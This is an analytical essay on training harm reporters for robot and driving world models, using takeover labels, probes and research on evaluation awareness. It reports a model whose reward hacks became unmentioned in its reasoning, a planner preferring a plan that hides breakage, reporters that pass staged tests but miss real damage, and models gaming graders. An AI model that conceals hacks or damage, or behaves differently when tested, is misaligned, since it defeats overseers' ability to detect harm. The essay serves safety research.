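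It is less convincing as a defence of keeping only confident cases, because that strategy can fail even when no superhuman knowledge is involved. That happened with Roger and colleagues' probes, which were trained only on easy stories and tended to score forged profits higher than real ones.

Christiano and colleagues' own objection is that a method that relies on people understanding an AI system's plans may stop working soon after the system surpasses humans in some important field, and developers may get little warning. Tests on episodes that people can check would not provide that warning, because the imitation of a thorough person and the direct translator would both pass them. Developers could reasonably use all four improvements on today's robots, but good results would not show that the same labels will work for a much more capable planner.

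### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers more evidence to judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

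If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On this rough calculation, the penalty did much more to change what the model wrote than to stop it from hacking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was not visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run, not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

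Developers could make the same mistake with a harm reporter if they trained it together with the planner on a reward that drops whenever the reporter predicts damage. The system could then increase its reward by causing less damage or by reporting less of it. To prevent this, developers can use the reporter's warnings to reject plans but keep the planner's reward from changing the reporter or the latent state it reads.

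### What only people can supply

In Lang and colleagues' formula, a human label combines B, the person's belief about what happened, with G, how good or bad the person thinks that would be. Every mistake in the CUDA example comes from B. Simulators, sensors and later inspections can improve on a person's beliefs about what happened, but they can't supply G.

People can recognize harm that a sensor or a rule may miss. If a robot leaves a wet ring on a workbench and another on an antique table, a moisture sensor gives the same reading for both, but the owner cares only about the table. If the robot tidies a half-finished jigsaw puzzle back into its box, a rule that checks for broken objects finds no damage because every piece is intact, but the person who spent a week on the puzzle would consider it damaged. The other label sources also depend on human judgment, since somebody had to decide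 how far a block must lean before it counts as fallen.

Developers can therefore ask people what counts as harm and use better evidence to establish what happened. For a simulated episode, they could show labellers the position and condition of every object, including those hidden from the robot's cameras. The labellers would then be nearly right about what happened, so their answers would mainly reflect their values. A reporter that imitated what people conclude from the camera images alone would not match these labels whenever the images were misleading. People may still disagree about what matters, and they can't judge kinds of damage they don't understand.

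Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. In their example, somebody replaces a chair one small piece at a time while its owner isn't looking. Whether it is still the same chair is debatable, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A reporter doesn't have to settle whether it is the same chair, as long as it distinguishes an undisturbed chair from one that somebody has worked to make look undisturbed.

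Christiano and colleagues think clear questions may be enough to keep people safe, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. People also wouldn't have to judge the distant future. In a rough proposal, a person compares possible versions of the next day, such as one in which they miss a meal, and chooses which future version of themselves they would trust to make the next choice. That version then does the same. Small errors could build up over many choices, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk whenever they make decisions that affect who they will become.

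## Labels from human interventions and safety-driver takeovers

A safety driver in a test car judges the vehicle while it moves and can take control before any damage occurs. A person with a remote control who walks behind a delivery robot does the same job. Engineers call this takeover a disengagement. Companies that test autonomous vehicles already log disengagements, so developers get the labels with little extra work. In the notation used earlier, the label is u(o₁, …, oₜ), because the supervisor has to decide without knowing how the episode would have ended.

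### How a takeover becomes a label

The log of a drive contains camera images, commands and a flag that switches from 0 to 1 when the person takes control. Developers can train a model to predict this flag several steps ahead. Alternatively, they can mark a window of length w before each takeover as dangerous:

yₜ = 1 if a takeover begins between t and t + w, and 0 otherwise.

All other time under automatic control then counts as safe.

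The right length for the window labelled dangerous before a takeover depends on how quickly the driver reacts. Suppose a car starts to drift towards a parked van and the driver grabs the wheel 1.5 seconds later. A one-second window labels the first half second of the drift as safe, while a five-second window labels the 3.5 seconds of safe driving before the drift as dangerous. A more alert driver might react in 0.8 seconds and a tired one in 2.5, so no fixed window is right for every driver.

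Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, point out that an earlier method needs a carefully tuned setting to decide which actions led to an intervention. Their own method has no window. It gives the interrupted action a value of −1 and the person's replacement a value of +1, and it treats actions that nobody interrupted as acceptable. A further rule links each action to what follows:

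Q(s, a) ≈ γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where Q is the value of an action, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Two real robots learned their tasks this way in under 15 minutes. But these values would make poor harm labels. An action that leads into a dangerous state inherits the value of the best action available there, which may be the supervisor's correction, so the original mistake can look harmless.

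In the driving study *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert takes over under any of three conditions, which concern following, collisions and restarting. The developers then label the moments before the takeover with a written warning about the coming problem. A reporter could learn from these labels what kind of danger lies ahead, but only for dangers the conditions cover.

A driver's foot reaches the brake before the takeover flag switches, so a model that receives the pedal signal can detect a takeover that has already begun. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark of everyday driving with driver assistance, therefore separates detection from anticipation. In the anticipation task, the model gets five seconds of data with no trace of the driver's takeover action. It still gets information about the driver's state, so it could predict some takeovers from the driver rather than the road.

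### A robot that plans to avoid disengagements

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) built a small robot that navigates pavements by predicting disengagements. A person followed it and took over if it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back onto the pavement and returned control to the robot.

The network takes the current camera image and a sequence of H steering commands, and predicts the probability of being disengaged at each step:

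f(oₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁) → d̂ₜ, …, d̂ₜ₊H₋₁.

The planner searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, carries out the first command and plans again. The cost function can also include a preferred direction, but the researchers switched that term off because their routes had no junctions.

If a takeover happened partway through a sequence, the log has no robot actions for the remaining steps. Kahn and colleagues fill in those steps with randomly chosen actions and label them all as disengaged. This assumes that the robot could not have recovered by itself after that point, so a robot that could have backed out of a driveway gets the same labels as one that hit a wall.

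The data covered 17.4 km and six hours, with a record every half metre and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres. Since most records show normal driving, half of each training batch consisted of sequences that ended in a disengagement. The researchers then tested the robot on 2.3 km of pavement that was new to it:

| Method | Average distance before a disengagement |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
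| Imitation of normal driving | 13.4 m |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 2.0 m |

All three methods used the same data set, although the imitation method left out data within 2 metres of a disengagement. The researchers could not reproduce the rival methods perfectly. In a separate test on 1.3 km of pavement, further training raised LaND's average distance from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. The extra data came from the same stretch, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the route.

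LaND shows that a robot can learn to steer from takeovers, but it doesn't show that takeovers measure harm. The network predicts only the supervisor's flag, which makes it an evaluation simulator by design. The test score also counts the supervisor's decisions, so a robot that avoided only the dangers a supervisor notices would get a perfect score.

### Intervention labels on top of a world model

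Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) came closer to a harm reporter in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. They trained an encoder and a dynamics model for a robot arm, froze the latent state and trained a failure classifier on it. The classifier has three classes: normal operation, the moments just before an intervention, which count as failure, and the intervention itself. They separated the last two because interventions and failures often occur in similar states, and doing so made the classifier more accurate.

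In use, the system predicts 200 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averages the classifier's outputs. If it classifies enough recent moments as failures, it calls a person. A second check calls for help when the predicted states are unlike those in the human demonstrations. The main advantage is that the robot can provide training data without breaking anything.

By the third round of use, the robot and its supervisor together completed 82.9% to 100% of attempts at four tasks, including gear assembly. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method of asking for help, the rate was 57.5% to 88.1%.

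The researchers also tested how closely the monitor matched a person who watched all the time. They scored agreement as the number of time steps both marked as failure, divided by the number at least one marked, so 1 is a perfect match. The monitor scored between 0.205 and 0.317, while the best competing method on each task scored between 0.078 and 0.197. Each task had only one human supervisor, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits.

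Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, with a system called Sirius-Fleet. Many tasks share one frozen world model, and each task has its own small failure classifier. With five operators, the robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time, in simulation and on real robots. The monitor's overlap with human interventions ranged from 45.0% for turning off a tap to 99.4% for setting up a coffee mug.

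The researchers illustrate three interventions in detail, all made for good reasons but none because of damage. In one the robot was not aiming at the object, in another it paused while grasping, and in the third its arm was too stiff to bend down.

Both systems also leave a gap in their labels, because a person watches everything in the first round but afterwards only when the monitor raises an alarm. Unwatched steps enter the data as steps without an intervention, just like steps that someone watched and approved. A hazard that the supervisor missed in the first round may therefore trigger no alarm in the second and count as normal operation again. The check for unfamiliar states can catch some of these cases, because it doesn't depend on intervention labels. But in Sirius-Fleet this check becomes less strict as interventions become rarer, because the researchers treat intervention frequency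 as a measure of how well the robot performs. The check would also become less strict if the supervisor intervened less often only because they were paying less attention.

### One hundred hazardous approaches

Imagine that a test car approaches other road users 1,000 times, and that 100 of these approaches are hazardous. The supervisor notices 70 of the hazards and takes over. The supervisor also takes over 40 times when there is no hazard:

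| | Takeover | No takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not hazardous | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

As hazard labels, the takeovers have a precision of 70/110, or 64%, and a recall of 70/100, or 70%. The labels are still correct for 93% of all approaches, because most approaches are uneventful. The developers can't calculate any of these percentages from the log, which contains only the totals in the bottom row.

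A reporter that identified every hazard correctly would disagree with 70 labels (the 30 missed hazards and the 40 needless takeovers), while one that predicted the supervisor perfectly would disagree with none. As with faulty sensors, training rewards the reporter for copying the 30 misses if they are predictable, such as when a roof pillar blocks the view, but not if they are random lapses of attention.

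The example also shows that using supervisors to test a monitor can penalize it for finding hazards they missed. The perfect hazard reporter would score only 70/140, or 0.5, on the overlap measure that Liu, Dass and colleagues used, counted here in approaches instead of time steps.

### What makes a supervisor step in

A takeover depends on a belief and on a threshold for acting. Let p be the probability of a collision in the supervisor's mind, L the cost of a collision and k the cost of a needless takeover. If taking over would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile when

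p × L > k, or p > k/L.

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless takeover, the supervisor should take over whenever the probability of a collision is above 1%. If the employer starts to complain about needless takeovers, the supervisor might treat them as ten times worse than before, which would raise the threshold to 10%. The labels would then change even though the car and the road had not. A person who labels a recording answers "damage" only if they think damage was more than 50% likely, so takeovers will usually include many more harmless cases than recordings labeled "damage" do.

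A safety driver's trust in the car affects whether and when they take over. A driver who trusts the car may wait because they expect it to brake, while a driver who saw it fail yesterday may step in early. Attention affects whether the driver notices the hazard, and reaction time affects when the takeover appears in the log.

What the driver can see also matters. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines moments when a car with driver assistance closes in on the vehicle ahead. It measures excess looming, which is based on how fast an approaching object grows in the driver's view. For each extra 0.01 per second, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. This is an association, but it held up in comparisons within the same drive. A driver may have no such cue for a patch of ice, because ice doesn't loom.

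Takeovers can also reflect the supervisor's preferences. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a person supervised a simulated drone as it learned to land on a small platform. The person intervened whenever the drone's unwanted behaviour diverged from what that person would have done, so a safe but unusual approach could prompt a takeover. The person also watched live video, while the drone's controller received only 15 numbers, such as its speed and the position of the landing pad, so some takeovers may have been impossible to predict from those numbers.

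### The collision that didn't happen

A successful takeover prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. If the safety driver brakes and there is no collision, the log is the same whether the car was about to hit a cyclist or about to stop by itself.

Suppose that each of the 100 hazardous approaches has a 20% chance of ending in a collision if nobody steps in. On average, the 70 justified takeovers then prevent 14 collisions. The supervisor made 110 takeovers altogether, so the labels have a precision of 64% for hazards but only 13% for damage, and nobody can tell from the log which 14 takeovers prevented a collision. The 30 unnoticed hazards lead to six collisions, which later inspection can reveal, and 24 close calls, which may leave no trace.

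Labelling by observed damage alone would be worse. All six collisions occur in approaches without a takeover, and the 110 approaches with a takeover end without damage. A reporter trained on those outcomes would learn to predict no harm when a child runs in front of the car, because supervisors always brake for children. This is the selective-labels problem again, except that the supervisor interrupts the plan partway through instead of vetoing it beforehand.

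Developers can estimate the missing outcome by replaying the scene in a simulator without the takeover. They reconstruct the positions and speeds from the log, let the driving software continue and check for a collision. The answer can depend on small details. A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay t, with deceleration b, stops after

v × t + v²/(2b).

Suppose the car was travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, when the driver took over. If the car would have braked at 6 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay, it would have needed 26.3 metres to stop and would have hit the lorry at about 31 km/h. If it would have braked at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, it would have needed 18.6 metres and stopped in time. A small error in the assumed road grip could reverse the label.

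Other road users are harder to reconstruct because their recorded movements include their reactions to the takeover. If the driver behind braked because the supervisor did, a simple replay would show that car braking for no reason. The developers need a model of how people would have behaved without the takeover.

Even an accurate replay of the 110 takeovers would correct only the positive labels. To find the 24 close calls, developers would also have to replay uninterrupted approaches with small changes, such as having a pedestrian step out half a second earlier.

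### What California counts

Public disengagement figures have the same weaknesses as the labels, and California recently stopped collecting them in their old form. The earlier regulation, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode after the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and says it did not provide "meaningful safety insights".

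The difference between those descriptions is a reason to distrust the figures. In the worked example, two companies with identical driving could report different totals: one that counted only takeovers required for safety might report 70, while one that counted every takeover would report 110.

The California DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, a change the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant since the first driverless permits in 2018. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test with a driver on board to report each takeover made in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from doing its part of the driving reliably. Companies submit the reports monthly, with the time, place and cause of each event. They must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have ended well. The duty begins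 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of the update.

The new count leaves out a driver's purely precautionary takeovers, but it still measures failures rather than danger. It includes harmless sensor faults that led the driver to take over, and misses hazards that the driver never noticed. Somebody at the company also has to decide whether a malfunction caused each takeover. A company could improve its figures by moving its tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs. The separate monthly mileage reports let readers calculate a rate, but they don't correct for how difficult the roads are.

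Another new reporting requirement depends less on the driver's judgment. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, companies must report each time the automated system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more. A harm reporter could use these events as extra evidence, although a car may also brake hard for a nonexistent hazard or fail to brake for a real one.

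### When predicting the supervisor is the right aim

Some applications require predicting what a supervisor would do. A monitor that decides when to call a person works as intended if it calls when that person would want to intervene. A company deciding how many remote operators to employ needs a forecast of all takeovers, including needless ones. Sometimes the supervisor's wishes also define the task. Kahn and colleagues' robot had to stay out of driveways because its supervisor enforced that rule, whether or not the robot would have damaged anything there.

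Predicting takeovers is the wrong aim when people rely on the reporter to find dangers that supervisors miss, or to replace the supervisors. Suppose a car's wheel sensors detect the first signs of ice on a road that looks dry. The world model predicts a skid, but drivers in the training data took over only once the car had started to slide. A reporter trained on a short window before those takeovers learns to warn when the driver is about to react, although the latent state contained information about the danger several seconds earlier. If a skid corrects itself before the driver reacts, the label is "safe" throughout.

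Developers can separate the two questions by training one output to predict takeovers and another to predict damage if nobody steps in. For the damage output, a takeover should count as a missing outcome until a replay or other evidence supplies one. In the worked example, this would initially remove 110 of the 1,000 approaches from the damage labels, including 70 of the 100 hazards. The developers would have to replay those scenes before the reporter had many dangerous examples to learn from.

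## World models that also predict their overseers

A world model that learns from recordings with people in them has to predict what those people do. For example, a kitchen robot might knock a glass off the counter while its owner is on camera. In the next few seconds, an owner who is facing the counter fetches a dustpan, while one who is wearing headphones and looking at a phone doesn't move. To predict both outcomes correctly, the model must distinguish a breakage the owner noticed from one the owner missed.

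A model could predict many of these scenes with a crude rule, such as "people turn round after a crash", without representing what the owner believes. The rule fails when the owner acts on a mistaken belief. For example, the robot cracks a mug and puts it in the cupboard with the crack facing the wall. A minute later the owner fills the mug with coffee, which runs across the table. To predict both the pouring and the spill from the moment the cupboard closes, the model has to represent that the mug is cracked and that the owner thinks it is intact.

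A world model that also predicts its overseers may represent "damage occurred" and "the overseer thinks damage occurred" separately in its latent state, depending on its training data. Logs of supervised driving contain many cases of people braking for things they have just seen, and representing what those people believe can help a model predict when they will brake. Representing beliefs doesn't help a model predict recordings of an empty warehouse, because there are no people in them.

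A learned model of the overseer removes one reason to expect an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the direct translator might be faster than the human simulator because it can reuse the predictor's inferences. But if the world model has already computed the overseer's belief to predict the overseer's behaviour, the human simulator can reuse that result too, and only has to read a different part of the latent state.

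The belief in the latent state may be that of someone other than the labeller, though. The owner in the kitchen heard the glass break, but a labeller watching a silent recording did not, so the reports of a reporter that read the owner's belief would sometimes differ from the labels. Takeover labels avoid this mismatch because the safety driver whom the world model learns to predict also produces the labels.

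### How a probe divides its weight

Suppose the latent state contains one number for damage, d, and one for the overseer's belief that there is damage, b. In clear episodes, both are 0 or both are 1. A linear probe computes w₁d + w₂b, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit every label perfectly. Developers usually add a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂², which among these weights is smallest when each is one half. A hidden breakage has d = 1 and b = 0, so the probe gives it 0.5, halfway between "no damage" and "damage".

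Now suppose the world model represents the overseer's belief on a larger scale, so that b is 0 or 2 while d is still 0 or 1. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A hidden breakage then scores only 0.2, and the probe gives no warning. If d had twice the range of b instead, the same breakage would score 0.8.

A trained reporter can therefore be a blend of the direct translator and the human simulator, in proportions that nobody chose. It may well lean towards reporting what the overseer believes. A person rushing across the room changes a large part of the picture, whereas a hairline crack changes a few pixels, so representing the person's reaction accurately reduces a picture-prediction model's error more than representing the crack does.

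### A planner's choice among three plans

The damage that results depends on what the planner does with the report. Suppose a robot has to put away some glasses, and the planner scores each plan as

value − 10 × reported probability of damage.

Plan A carries the glasses a few at a time, which is slow. Plan B stacks them and carries them in one trip, in full view. Plan C also stacks them, but puts the stack at the back of a deep cupboard, where chips don't show. In the table, an alarm means that the overseer would conclude that something broke:

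| Plan | Value | Damage | Alarm | Score with direct translator | Score with human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2% | 2% | **4.8** | 4.8 |
| B | 8 | 60% | 58% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| C | 9 | 60% | 3% | 3.0 | **8.7** |

The planner selects A with the direct translator and C with the human simulator. C is as likely as B to break something but only one-twentieth as likely to raise an alarm. The world model makes the same correct predictions in both cases.

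The human simulator raises a plan's score by 10 × (probability of damage − probability of an alarm). That comes to 0.2 points for plan B and 5.7 for plan C. A developer who tested the robot only on plans like A and B would see almost no difference between the two reporters, and the human simulator would look like a good safety device.

A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty is λ instead of 10, the planner with the human simulator prefers A to C only when 5 − 0.02λ > 9 − 0.03λ, so λ has to exceed 400. A then scores less than −3, which is worse than staying still, with a value and a risk of 0. No penalty makes this planner choose A. It chooses C when the penalty is below 300 and stays still when it is above 300. With the direct translator, the planner chooses A at any penalty between about 7 and 250.

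Plans like C may be rare, but a planner finds rare plans if they score well. If one candidate in 1,000 hides its damage, a search through 9,000 candidates will include about nine such plans, and the damage happens if the planner picks any one of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter is supposed to remove the incentive to tamper with sensors, but a reporter of this kind would bring it back.

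### Predicted rescue

A direct translator can also miss danger if the world model predicts that somebody will prevent the damage. Suppose the training data come from cars with safety drivers. When a car headed for a stationary lorry, the driver nearly always braked, and the recording went on to show an undamaged car. A world model trained on these recordings will predict an undamaged car the next time too, and the direct translator will faithfully translate that prediction as "no damage".

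Suppose the driver takes over in 95% of such scenes. After a takeover the risk of a collision is 2%, and without one it is 90%. The world model should then predict a collision with probability

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 6.4%.

This forecast is correct for a supervised car. If the company takes it as evidence that the car can drive alone and removes the driver, the risk becomes 90%, about 14 times the reported figure. If drivers stay but relax because the reporter rarely warns them, and take over in only 80% of these scenes, the risk still rises to about 20%.

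A planner makes the problem worse because it will prefer plans that depend on a rescue. If a route towards the lorry has a value of 9, it scores 9 − 0.64, or about 8.4, on the formula used for the glasses. Even with a perfectly honest reporter, the planner would choose this route over a safe alternative that scores 4.8 and leave the driver to prevent the crash. If the report assumed that nobody would step in, the route would score 0. Kitchen robots could likewise learn to rely on their owners if the owners usually caught falling plates.

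Whether this happens depends on which actions the world model receives. If its input is what the automated system *commanded*, the driver's takeover is part of how the world responds, and the model learns to predict it. If its input is the steering and braking that the car actually *carried out*, whether by the system or the driver, the takeover appears as an action instead. Given a plan to keep going, the second model can't predict an undamaged car by assuming a takeover, because the plan rules one out. But its data contain hardly any cars that kept going towards a lorry, so it has to extrapolate to predict what that plan would cause.

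The human simulator misses damage that people would overlook, whereas predicted rescue hides dangers so obvious that people reliably prevent them. For these obvious dangers, the prediction that a person will take over is itself a useful warning. If the latent state contains that prediction, a second output trained on takeovers can report it.

### Forecasts that assume nobody steps in

The natural remedy is to ask the world model what would happen if nobody intervened. Developers can give it an extra input, U, which is 1 for episodes with a takeover and 0 for the rest, and set U to 0 whenever they want a forecast. Unfortunately, this answers a different question. Two quantities look alike:

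- P(damage | z, a, U = 0) is the risk in episodes where nobody happened to intervene.
- P(damage | z, a, do(U = 0)) is the risk if something prevents an intervention, whether or not a person would have wanted one.

A network trained on logs learns the first quantity, but a developer who plans to remove the driver needs the second. The two differ because drivers tend not to take over when the situation is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 approaches to other road users, the 890 without a takeover included six collisions, or 0.7%. If nobody had ever taken over, the 100 hazardous approaches would have led to about 20 collisions, or 2% of all approaches. Setting U to 0 would therefore understate the average risk by a factor of three.

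The error is largest for the dangers that drivers notice best. If drivers take over in 95% of scenes with a lorry and 99.9% of scenes where a child runs into the road, 1,000 scenes of each kind leave 50 examples of an uninterrupted approach to a lorry and one to a child. These few examples are also unusual, because the driver may have waited while the lorry was already pulling away, or may have been looking elsewhere.

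A world model might still give a good answer by combining things it learned separately. It has seen how far a car travels on an empty road when nobody brakes, and it has seen where lorries stand, which together imply a collision. But its training doesn't guarantee that it will combine them correctly, because it had no recordings of such a case to correct its mistakes. A conventional physics calculation is easier to trust, at least for simple motion.

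As with vetoed plans, developers can also collect the missing cases where mistakes do little harm. A car on a closed track can drive at a foam copy of a lorry with nobody ready to brake. A kitchen robot can handle plastic cups, with nobody there to catch them in a randomly chosen tenth of its runs. Because the unsupervised runs are chosen at random, the two probabilities are equal, but only for those tasks.

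### Evidence that truth and belief can be read separately

When a latent state contains both the truth and somebody's belief about it, a harm reporter is useful only if it can extract the truth without the belief. Experiments on language models suggest that this is often possible.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so they should accept 35 + 42 = 87 and reject 35 + 42 = 77.

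The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal states, using only prompts with Alice. A probe could fit those labels equally well by predicting the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give. Clear episodes leave the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. Prompts with Bob distinguish the two possibilities, because the model's answers to those prompts are often wrong.

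To measure the result, Mallen and colleagues calculated

share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where each score is an AUROC: 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a probe that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones scores below 0.5. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on true labels for Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's own wrong answers. The best method compares the model's internal states after an answer of "true" and after an answer of "false". When the researchers moved it from Alice's prompts to Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap.

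They also made the test harder by training on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is close to training a harm reporter when developers can label only the cases they understand. On average, the best probe scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. Results varied widely between tasks. The probe recovered 92% when the question was whether a product review was positive, but only 40% on science questions.

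The results also depended on which layer was probed. In the middle layers, probes usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts. In later layers, some instead predicted what the model would output, even though they were trained on the same labels. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs close to its best on familiar data. A developer could try the same rule on a world model, where the last layers may hold more information about how the predicted scene will look than about what happened in it.

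A separate experiment used no examples of untruthful behaviour. The researchers recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of responses was on harder ones. For the best probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Such a detector can show that the model is reaching its answer in an unfamiliar way, but it can't identify the right answer.

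These results are much better than those of Roger and colleagues, whose probes trained on easy stories rated forged profits above real ones. One possible reason is that fine-tuning with Alice's correct answers trained the models to compute the truth, which Roger and colleagues' setup did not do directly. Bob is also a poor stand-in for an overseer, because his mistakes follow a fixed rule about the question, while an overseer's mistakes depend on what the cameras showed.

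To study beliefs that belong to a particular person, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote two sets of false statements for each figure. One set contained errors the person would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and the other contained errors on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since every statement is false, a probe that separates the two sets detects whether the character would endorse a statement. A second probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, detects truth.

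The researchers measured the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was −0.003, so the direction for "believed in that era" was almost unrelated to the direction for truth.

This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large language model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give matching answers. In the example with d and b, the directions for damage and belief are exactly perpendicular, yet their values agree in every clear episode. The result shows that the language model doesn't use one direction for both purposes, but a reporter trained on clear cases could still learn a mixture.

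Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters slightly raised the truth score of the errors those characters would have accepted, by 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. The models could speak fluently as the character while the probe still scored the character's errors well below true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may partly measure how plausible or coherent a statement is. After the fine-tuning, the accepted errors scored 0.43, well above the average false statement, and most of that gap must have existed before the fine-tuning.

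Other kinds of training changed the truth reading much more. One was training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the same Llama model, this training raised the scores of falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, so that probes trained before and after it had a cosine of only about 0.58. Developers who continue to train a world model after fitting its reporter should therefore expect to recheck the reporter and perhaps retrain it.

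All of this evidence comes from models that process text. ContactGuard and FARM showed that reporters can read failure from robots' latent states, but their labels recorded only how each attempt ended, so neither can show whether a reporter would confuse damage with a bystander's belief about it. A direct test would need robot episodes in which damage and belief vary independently: noticed damage, unnoticed damage, false alarms and uneventful runs. Sensors could detect the damage, and researchers could ask the bystander what happened. A good damage probe would give noticed and unnoticed damage the same score.

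### Awareness of being evaluated

Some language models already reason about the people and programs that judge them. The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness, than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing so. He expects future Astra models to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

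OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines *verbalized metagaming* as written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It defines *oversight gaming* as the special case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that its metagaming measurements cover only written reasoning, so they miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

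An earlier OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), traces how this reasoning developed in the model o3. During a period of capabilities training that included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, since metagaming also became more common in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same.

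In one example, the instructions forbid the model to use code for its calculations, and it considers whether anyone could tell if it did. It concludes that the people monitoring it would see the code run, and decides to obey. This reasoning includes a rough model of what an overseer can observe and what would follow. Training can therefore produce a model of an overseer without anyone asking for one, although here it came from training with rewards, not from predicting recordings of people.

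Evaluation awareness falls far short of the overseer model that a human simulator would need. Recognising a test means judging the situation as a whole, but a human simulator must predict, for example, whether a particular overseer would think a mug was intact from a particular camera angle. The system cards contain no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a separate internal variable for such predictions, or that a probe trained on damage labels would read it.

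The model may also be wrong about its graders. OpenAI explains that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards obedience. Some of o3's reasoning was so tangled that the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

A model that doesn't write about its overseers may still have ideas about them. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

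For a harm reporter, the most direct danger is a world model that represents which episodes the developers have staged. In the earlier example, all 1,000 episodes are labelled with overseers' verdicts, including 20 with hidden breakages. Suppose the developers add 50 episodes with breakages that they hid on purpose and labelled correctly. The direct translator disagrees with the labels on the 20 ordinary episodes with hidden breakages, and the human simulator disagrees with them on the 50 staged ones. A reporter that gives the truth in staged episodes and the overseer's verdict everywhere else matches every label. It would pass every test built from staged breakages but still miss the 20 real ones.

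## Training methods that separate what is true from what people conclude

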